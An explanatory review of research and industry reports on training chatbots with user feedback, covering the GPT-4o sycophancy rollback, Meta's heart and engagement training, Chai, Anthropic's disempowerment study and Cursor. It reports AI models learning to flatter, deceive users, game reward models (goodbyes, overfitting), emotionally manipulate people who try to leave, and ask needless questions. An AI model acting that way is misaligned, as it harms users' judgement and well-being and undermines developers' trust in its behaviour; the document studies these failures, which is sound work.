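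In therapy-talk, safety training mattered more than model size. Two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models. The protection from safety training may also depend on the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the higher-scoring ones, whereas Williams and colleagues picked the best conversations from a pool of 160.

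Suppose a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer once in 200 attempts. A pool of 160 answers has a 55% chance of containing at least one, and if the user responds very favorably to it, it becomes one of only ten positive examples. Eshuijs and colleagues generated five answers per prompt, and a group that size has a 2.5% chance of containing a harmful one. Their run of 600 prompts would still produce about 15 harmful answers, so GRPO makes the harmful behavior harder to discover but doesn't rule it out. A company that trains on its most popular conversations is closer to the KTO procedure.

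Models that scored worse on an existing sycophancy test before training went on to target gameable users more in action-advice, but the scores did not predict this in therapy-talk. This is compatible with Williams and colleagues' finding, which was about whether such tests could detect harm after training. Eshuijs and colleagues also checked their automated measure of harm by rating 150 answers themselves. Its ratings matched theirs almost as closely as theirs matched one another's. They could not check the simulated users' ratings against those of real people, and ratings from a second language model often differed from the first model's.

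### Realistic users and longer conversations

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. They brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked and rated them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played each participant in a copy of the experiment.

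The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. They predicted individuals' judgements much less accurately than those individuals' own consistency would allow. They also raised different topics, were too similar to one another, and reacted differently from people as conversations went on. Simulated users may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a population likes on average. They are a weaker guide to targeting, which depends on differences between people, and to how a long conversation changes people.

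Williams and colleagues also had trouble with long conversations. When they trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. So far, these experiments neither support nor refute the theoretical prediction that a chatbot will learn to change people when enough later ratings count. Zhu and colleagues' method at Slingshot AI avoids long training conversations by basing rewards on predictions of later behaviour. It also lets a developer put a negative weight on any behaviour that turns out to be a sign of gaming, which a single thumbs rating does not allow.

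Training on users' reactions could also go wrong even if no users are vulnerable to manipulation. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model updates continuously on feedback from simulated users, who praise only broad qualities such as clarity and accept refusals without objection. If misalignment can emerge even in this setting, as the title indicates, removing vulnerable users from the data would not be enough to make continuous training safe.

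### Does it matter whether the chatbot knows its rater?

Williams and colleagues argue that user feedback is easier to game than annotator feedback because a model usually has no information about its annotator and can exploit only weaknesses shared by the whole annotator pool. They did not train any model on annotators' ratings, so their experiments do not test this comparison.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let $R_i(y)$ be the rating that person $i$ gives to answer $y$. A model that knows nothing about its raters has to choose one answer for everyone, while a model that knows them can choose the best answer for each. It can never do worse by knowing them:

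$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\max_y R_i(y)\big] \;\geq\; \max_y \mathbb{E}_i\big[R_i(y)\big].$$

Suppose that 98 users in 100 rate a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 3, while the other two rate the candid answer 2 and the flattering one 10. A model that cannot tell them apart does best by being candid with everyone, which earns an average rating of 7.88. If it can tell them apart, it does best by flattering only those two, which raises the average to 8.04. The same inequality applies to harmless personalisation, such as giving shorter answers to people who prefer them.

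This comparison holds the raters' judgement fixed, but annotators and users also differ in what they know. If a chatbot invents a qualification for the job applicant's cover letter, she will know that it is false, but an annotator will not. She may also see the outcome. This knowledge makes user feedback harder to game, provided that users rate the answer after they learn the truth. The booking conversations end long before the traveller reaches the hotel, so the simulation leaves out the knowledge that would make a user a better judge than an annotator.

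Annotators have a different advantage in therapy-talk, where they don't share the user's craving. Williams and colleagues say any outside judge would see that the chatbot's worst answers should not count as good examples. Paid annotators would probably reject those answers even if the model knew all about the annotators. The most shocking results therefore depend heavily on letting the person who wants the harmful thing rate the answer.

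Other weaknesses are common to almost everyone. No user in booking-assistance can see the error message, so the chatbot can lie without having any information about the user. Carroll points out that a model will still learn about shared weaknesses from the feedback even if developers withhold information about individuals. Wen and colleagues' results with paid evaluators fit this, since their models misled people without having any information about them.

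Kirk and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on how much knowledge of the individual adds. They trained one model on the pooled ratings from the earlier study and another that also learned a profile for each participant. These participants were paid but had written their own prompts, so they fall somewhere between annotators and users. They preferred both models to the generic model the researchers had started from, but the profiles added very little. Training on their preferences also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Since the pooled model had no profiles, shared tastes seem to be enough to encourage these traits.

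This weakens the argument about information for everyday sycophancy. It is much weaker evidence about targeting, because each profile rested on about 45 ratings and the reported gain is an average over everyone. In the invented example above, a model that learned to flatter its two most susceptible users in every hundred would raise its average rating by only 0.16 points.

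## Thumbs ratings in deployed chatbots

The raters in Williams and colleagues' experiments were language models with written instructions about what to like. Companies have also trained chatbots on ratings from real users. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

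OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A week after the launch, OpenAI said in an early assessment that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

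Invented numbers show how two changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose that a candid review of the job applicant's cover letter beats a flattering one by 0.2 on the primary reward but loses to it by 0.6 on predicted thumbs. If thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the candid review leads by

$$0.2(1-w) - 0.6w.$$

With $w = 0.22$, candour's lead is 0.024, so training still favours candour. Suppose that memory lets the chatbot flatter the applicant more personally, which widens the gap in thumbs from 0.6 to 0.8. Candour's lead becomes −0.02, so training favours flattery. Either memory or the thumbs reward alone would have left candour ahead.

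OpenAI did not report comparing the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have been needed to isolate the reward's effect. The thumbs data may not have been entirely new. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models how to behave.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

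The A/B tests were also a weak check on this reward because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings by flattery would probably do well. The testers' unease was more informative because it didn't depend on what users had clicked.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

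### How return visits helped to choose the version

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of how OpenAI chose this model, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update, and OpenAI narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and chose HH.

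In this account, return visits influenced which finished model was chosen, but the employees did not describe them as a training reward. It is unclear how much return visits mattered, since users also preferred HH and it might have been chosen for that reason alone.

The reporters explain the failure more bluntly than OpenAI does, writing that the teams who examined HH traced it to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain why the March version was sycophantic.

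OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, and it still called user feedback critical to its decisions. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company also looks at whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

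### What training on hearts changed

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows the effect of user feedback in training more clearly. Han and colleagues compared three models whose training differed only in the weight of the heart reward, testing each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
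| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised hearts by 28% (95% interval about 19% to 37%), and the smaller weight raised them by 9.7% (about 1% to 19%). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

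Han and colleagues describe the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but only differences between these scores have a clear meaning, not percentage changes. If the gap of 0.25 applied to every answer, the Bradley-Terry formula implies an annotator would prefer the model without the heart reward about 56% of the time. The heart-trained models wrote answers about as long as before, but more cheerful and with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

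The models also learned to say goodbye. People often press the heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The model with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to someone typing gibberish. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The heart reward covered only one message at a time, so a model lost none of it by ending a conversation early.

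This problem differs from flattery. Satisfied users are likely to press the heart and leave, so the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts. The chatbot exploited that association by saying goodbye early, which does not make users satisfied.

However, the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. In the model with the larger weight, about 2,080 more messages in every 100,000 contained "bye". Even if these messages received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about two of the 28 extra hearts. The warmer tone is a likelier explanation for most of the rest, and it appeals to a taste users already had.

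Han and colleagues limited the goodbyes by giving predicted hearts a smaller weight. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which would stop a model from trading helpfulness for hearts. That should work against pointless farewells, but less well against flattery that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

### Long-term satisfaction as a remedy

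OpenAI blamed the April update partly on focusing too much on short-term feedback, and said it was revising its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Han and colleagues likewise suggest exploring retention and trust as signals. OpenAI did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

Developers could ask users about a particular answer later. The applicant might give a flattering review a thumbs-up on the day and regret it a month later, when no employer has invited her to an interview. Her later judgement would count against flattery, much as feedback after a purchase did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

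Return visits are another possible measure, but HH had already done well on it during the A/B test. A longer test might have revealed the irritation that followed the launch, although those who complained were ChatGPT's most vocal users and may not have been typical.

With either measure, a longer horizon can also reward a chatbot for changing the user, for example by giving the applicant a lasting desire for praise. A late rating is therefore most useful when it is about an outcome she can check, such as whether the letter led to an interview, and least useful when it is about how much she enjoys the chatbot.

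### Ratings of conversations that could distort judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines what thumbs ratings reward in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers call a person disempowered when her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. They rated three kinds of disempowerment potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

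| | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates a questionable belief or leaves a misperception unchallenged | Claude confirms a delusion or fabricates information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

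A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, and more than 95% of its ratings in a check were within one level of the human label. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The model could rate a conversation moderate when people would call it mild and still pass the check, yet the cutoff in the analysis of thumbs ratings falls between those two levels.

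The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe potential for reality distortion in roughly one in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in one in 2,100, and for action distortion in one in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

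Sharma and colleagues took thumbs ratings from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them. The rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. This was true in every subject area, so it isn't simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding ones.

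Timing could explain part of the difference. Disempowerment potential became more common over the period, and thumbs-up rates also rose, from a low of 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in the best months. Interactions with disempowerment potential therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave thumbs-up more often overall. If all of them had come from the best months, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate 3.9 points above the overall figure. Comparing interactions within the same month would remove this effect.

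The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Thumbs-up rates were substantially below the baseline when users appeared to have adopted value judgements or taken actions that were not their own. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it at once. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. When users had come to believe something false, however, their ratings stayed above the baseline. Most of these users showed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Ratings given after the consequences may therefore correct bad advice about a message but not a false belief, because the user still thinks that Claude was right.

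### Who clicks the thumbs

All these figures describe people who chose to rate. Anthropic notes that users are more likely to rate an interaction that stands out, so the data probably contain too many very good and very bad ones. This can create a difference in ratings even where there is none in satisfaction. If a share $s$ of users are satisfied, and satisfied users are $k$ times as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, the share of thumbs-ups is

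$$\frac{sk}{sk + (1-s)}.$$

Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied in both ordinary conversations and conversations with disempowerment potential. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, 80% of those ratings will be thumbs-ups. If satisfied users are one and a half times as likely as dissatisfied users to rate conversations with disempowerment potential, because those conversations felt more personal, 86% of the ratings will be thumbs-ups. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favour conversations with disempowerment potential, even though they satisfy the same share of users.

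Changes in who rates also make the trend hard to interpret. Disempowerment potential increased most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued gradually over several months. Sharma and colleagues suggest that fewer people may complain as the models make fewer basic mistakes, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The researchers found that mental health conversations tended to have more disempowerment potential in months when they made up more of the feedback, with a correlation of 0.92. But both measures rose over the 14 months, so they would correlate even if their causes were unrelated.

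Meta's method avoids one form of this bias but introduces another. In its A/B tests, Meta divided the number of hearts by the number of all messages, including those nobody reacted to, and random assignment made the groups comparable. But a model can still gain hearts by steering conversations towards moments when people tend to press the button, as Meta's model did with its goodbyes.

### From ratings to preference models

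Whether a bias in thumbs ratings reaches a chatbot depends on the reward used in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply from a chatbot, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers then varied how many answers the preference model could choose from, because a larger choice selects more strongly for answers it scores highly.

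Giving the preference model more answers to choose from did not substantially change how often it chose disempowering ones. The model did not show the strong preference for them that raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them either. The researchers did not test a preference model trained only on thumbs ratings, so the experiment cannot show what such a model would reward.

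The judgements of "disempowering" were also noisy, and sometimes depended on small differences between answers. In one example, a parent asks how to handle a three-year-old's tantrum over the television being off. Both answers advise keeping it off. The preference model gave 1.25 to the answer that only gave instructions, and 0.56 to the one that added that the parent knows the child best. The first counts as disempowering, though many parents would probably call it good advice.

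### Whether the users had changed

Users' existing preferences can explain most of these ratings. GPT-4o's testers seem to have enjoyed agreement, and Meta's users preferred a cheerful tone. In Claude's conversations with reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was agreement with beliefs users already held, while outright fabrication was rare. Anthropic stresses that users actively sought such answers. A thumbs-up in these cases is evidence of an existing bias and does not by itself show that the chatbot changed the user.

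Some users were also misled. A person who gives a thumbs-up because Claude has "confirmed" that her colleagues are spying on her wrongly believes that the answer is accurate. The same would be true of anyone who took GPT-4o's praise for a bad business plan as an honest assessment.

There is weaker evidence that chatbots change their users. In most of the patterns of reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion grew during the conversation as users built on each confirmation, so a user's beliefs may have changed before she gave a rating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some felt the effects for weeks or months. Neither source compares a person's ratings before and after such a change, so neither can show that the change raised the ratings.

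The A/B tests also cannot show whether using a chatbot changes what people like, because each group rated different answers. If people give more hearts to a warmer model, they may have liked warmth from the start or grown to like it more during the test. A company could distinguish these explanations by assigning new users to a warm or a plain version for a month, then asking both groups to rate the same set of answers. If the warm version's users rated warm answers more highly, and their dropout rate was no higher, then a month with that version would have changed what they like.

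## Continuation and retention in deployed chatbots

Few users rate a chatbot's replies, but companies can observe whether each user continues a conversation and whether they return later. These behavioural signals are especially attractive to companies whose chatbots play characters or provide companionship, because such chatbots seldom have a correct answer to check against and the companies usually earn more when people stay longer. Meta has described in unusual detail how it pursues engagement with its AI characters.

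### Meta's development cycle

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but developers can measure engagement only after thousands of people have used a version for days. Nie and colleagues therefore trained on substitutes for engagement and measured engagement itself at the end of each cycle. After the public launch, a cycle went roughly as follows.

1. Meta released a version and collected its conversations with users and internal testers, leaving out unsafe and private material.
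2. Annotators read these conversations, or talked to a character themselves, and ranked alternative answers by how engaging they were.
3. A preference model learned to predict the rankings. Smaller models learned to predict what users would do, including p(continue), the probability that a user writes again within ten minutes.
4. Meta's models wrote several answers to recent messages. The next version learned to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each message, provided its score was high enough.
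5. Reinforcement learning trained the new version further. It took a fixed piece of a logged conversation and rewarded only the next answer.
6. Meta typically gave the new version to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, and compared the two groups for seven days.

The reinforcement learning gave the chatbot no credit for a user's later messages, but the seven-day test did count them.

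Meta also compared training a new version on logged conversations with its immediate predecessor to training it on older conversations. Using the newer conversations raised depth of engagement by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

### What the engagement tests measured

Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engages with the characters in period $d$ of the test and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be the user's total engagement. With $n$ users and $D$ periods, the two measures are

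$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}.$$

Nie and colleagues list daily participation and total messages sent as example inputs to these formulas. Breadth rises when people come back on more days, so it is a short-term measure of retention.

Depth excludes everyone who didn't engage, so it can rise when people leave. Suppose 60 light users send 5 messages each and 40 heavy users send 50 each. Depth is 23. If 20 of the light users stop using the product, depth rises about 20%, to 27.5, although nobody has sent more messages. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both.

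The table shows the change in each measure for the eight versions released after the public launch. The last two columns show how often the preference model chose the new version's answer over the old one's, where 50% means no preference.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal conversations | Win rate, user conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
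| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

The best results in the abstract, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, came from different versions, 14 and 13 respectively. The result for version 13 appears in the appendix, while the main text highlights versions 11 and 14, which had smaller gains in depth. Nie and colleagues also count seven of the eight versions as improving both measures, but their figures support six, because breadth fell slightly with version 8. Both gains were statistically significant in four versions.

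Each test compared a version with the previous one, so some of version 13's gain may only have made up for version 12's loss. Multiplying the two changes puts version 13 about 16% above version 11 in depth. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than more engaging conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and that feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10's characters began to send pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues consider the main reason for its gain.

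### Version 12

Users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% with version 12 (95% interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%), and breadth hardly changed, even though the preference model scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of user conversations. The win rate on internal conversations had dropped to 43.7%, an early sign that the improvement on user conversations did not carry over to others.

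Nie and colleagues diagnose reward-model overfitting, in which the chatbot had learned to write answers that the preference model overrated. They also mention excessive emojis, though their results table shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's answers, compared with 20.2% of version 10's. Users used version 12 less, and Meta did not report measuring whether their beliefs or preferences had changed, so the episode is not evidence that version 12 manipulated them.

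After this failure, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. The rule is a rough guide at best, because Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations and still produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates.

### Four biases in the user signals

Version 12 was also one of Meta's reasons for keeping its predictions of user behaviour out of direct reinforcement learning. Meta's other reasons were four biases that a chatbot could learn to exploit.

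Delayed feedback may lead a chatbot to ask too few questions or too many, depending on which message the feedback is attached to. Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the answer it makes possible. A model trained on those ratings learns to give long answers instead of asking useful questions. Cursor's coding model had the opposite problem and asked needless questions.

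People also tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. Nie and colleagues link this tendency to the sycophancy OpenAI reported in GPT-4o. The tendency also resembles the premature goodbyes in Meta's experiment with heart reactions.

The balance of positive and negative feedback differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict feedback fairly well by recognising the use, without judging the answer. This can be harmful even when every candidate answers the same message, because an answer can change the subject. If romantic role-play attracted more approval, a chatbot could gain by adding a little flirtation to its reply when a user requests a picture.

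Finally, the predictions gave too much weight to the user's existing mood and too little to the latest answer.

Most of these examples concern thumbs ratings. Nie and colleagues give less evidence against p(continue), which agreed closely with the preference model in a small study. They still used both signals only to help rank sample answers.

That restriction weakens the influence of user behaviour without removing it. Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 10% of its answers, and flattering answers always score higher on a signal. If the company uses that signal to pick the best of four answers, 34% of the chosen answers will contain flattery. If a new version imitated the chosen answers exactly, a second round of selection would raise the share to 81%. Meta's signals were only part of the ranking and the training data came from several sources, so any real effect would be smaller, but repeated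 selection can still make a behaviour more common.

Taking a feature out of the reward may not stop a chatbot from using it more often. Meta removed all emojis from the text that its reward model scored, so answers could not earn points for them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation.

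### Annotators as stand-ins for engagement

Meta relied mainly on annotators, but it asked them which answers were more engaging and then judged each version of the chatbot by how much people used it. Meta was therefore still pursuing its commercial objective, in a cleaner way than if it had trained directly on users' behaviour.

Annotators' choices depend heavily on their instructions. Suppose one review of a job applicant's cover letter tells her to rewrite the opening and then send it. Another ends by saying that something is also odd about her second paragraph and asking whether she would like to know what it is. An annotator looking for the more helpful review would probably choose the first because it lets the applicant finish. An annotator looking for the more engaging review might well choose the second because it gives her a reason to write again. Neither annotator gains anything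 from the applicant's next message, and the chatbot has not changed either of them.

People often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each pair of answers. Its models predicted a randomly chosen annotator's verdict only about 60% of the time, and training barely improved this. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised one model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. The annotators' shared taste seems to have been enough to increase engagement, since most chatbot versions trained on it did so.

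Annotators can reward only the effects they recognise or expect. They may guess that a compliment or an unanswered question will keep someone talking, but they are much less likely to foresee that months of warm answers will make someone dependent. Early dependence could show up as increased use in Meta's seven-day tests, but the tests could not distinguish it from ordinary enjoyment.

The other checks Nie and colleagues describe would not have distinguished them either. Meta tracked features such as false refusals, preachiness and answer length, and the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. None of the main response measures covered sycophancy or dependence. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred partly on well-being, but they measured success by use.

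### Chai's earlier experiment

Three years before Meta's report, Chai Research tried to increase engagement without annotators. Chai runs an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argued that annotators were slow and expensive and might find it hard to rank answers by engagement. They instead used 50 million partial conversations and took three kinds of label from users.

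- An answer counted as good if the user kept talking. In the simplest version one more message was enough.
- An answer counted as good if the user did not press the button that asks for a different one.
- An answer counted as good if it earned enough stars, on the occasions when the app asked for a rating.

A small reward model learned to predict a label. The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter GPT-J that Chai had fine-tuned on novels, wrote four answers to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. This selection process did not change the chatbot's weights. That limited the method's effect, because choosing among four answers can make any answer at most four times as common.

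In the main test, Irvine and colleagues gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days. They reported each version's figures relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

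Choosing answers to keep the conversation going produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding answers that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations but produced about twice that gain in retention. The margins of error for the last two rows overlap. The abstract says that a gain in conversation length of up to 70% "translates to" the rise in retention, but the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

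Continuation is therefore a poor substitute for retention, at least in this app. The success of the rejection label suggests that people came back partly because the chatbot made fewer mistakes. Other ordinary qualities, such as speed, also mattered. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay made conversations 3% shorter, and adding two seconds made them 6% shorter.

The experiment did not measure users' preferences, so it cannot show whether people came back from habit or because they liked the chatbot.

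### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

When a user wants to leave, the continuation label counts the last answer as a failure if the chatbot says goodbye and the user goes, but as a success if the chatbot says something that makes the user reply. Rewarding continuation therefore creates an incentive to obstruct goodbyes, whereas Meta's reward for hearts encouraged goodbyes.

Many companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps with 200 conversations each. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote four messages as the user, and the researchers then sent a goodbye and classified the app's reply. The replies were emotionally manipulative in 59% of conversations with PolyBuzz, 57% with Talkie, 31% with Replika, 26.5% with Character.ai and 13.5% with Chai, an average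 of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is devoted to well-being, gave no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. It replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

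| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
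| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. Curiosity and anger accounted for some of the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. The manipulative replies mostly exploited curiosity and good manners that people already had, and the experiment did not test for lasting changes in participants.

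The last column suggests that measuring return visits might discourage chatbots from pleading and grabbing, which made people want to abandon the app. It would do little against the promise of one more thing, which held people longest and did not significantly increase their wish to leave for good. However, people were stating their intentions about an app that didn't exist, and even that promise might become annoying with repeated use.

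De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning. Users write the characters on some of these apps, so a character may be possessive because a user described it that way. A model could also have learned from novels in its training data that lovers plead when they part. Flourish gave no such replies in the audit, which shows that a companion app need not behave like this, but it differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the reason. Chai's low rate is some evidence against a simple link with engagement training, since Chai had published a method for selecting answers by how likely users were to continue the conversation. But the audit came two years later, and Chai may have changed its method by then.

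To find the cause, a company could train two copies of one chatbot, using a continuation reward for only one, and compare their replies to the same goodbyes.

### Live training on coding users

Cursor's code editor, where users usually want to finish their work, provides the clearest examples of training on live behaviour. In September 2025 the company described how it trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion it shows. Cursor releases new models throughout the day and trains them on these responses, whereas it says other providers rely on fixed datasets or paid labellers.

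Cursor reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model trained with online RL made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came almost entirely from fewer interruptions. A reward based on user behaviour can therefore teach a model to interrupt people less, if the reward penalises unwanted output.

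By March 2026 Cursor was using similar training for Composer, the coding model discussed earlier. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A course by Daily Dose of DS gives these two behaviours as examples of what the training reward counts.

Meta and Cursor treat follow-up messages differently. Meta's p(continue) counts any reply within ten minutes as a success, while Cursor checks whether the follow-up expresses dissatisfaction and, if so, counts it as a failure. A follow-up can reflect pleasure or annoyance depending on the product, and even within one conversation, a company has to read the message to tell which.

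Cursor's remedies for Composer's two tricks show how much small details of the reward matter. Cursor stopped the broken tool calls by counting them as failures. The needless questions were harder to fix, because asking before a risky edit is often right. The reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking, so the rate of editing would have kept falling sharply. Cursor found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

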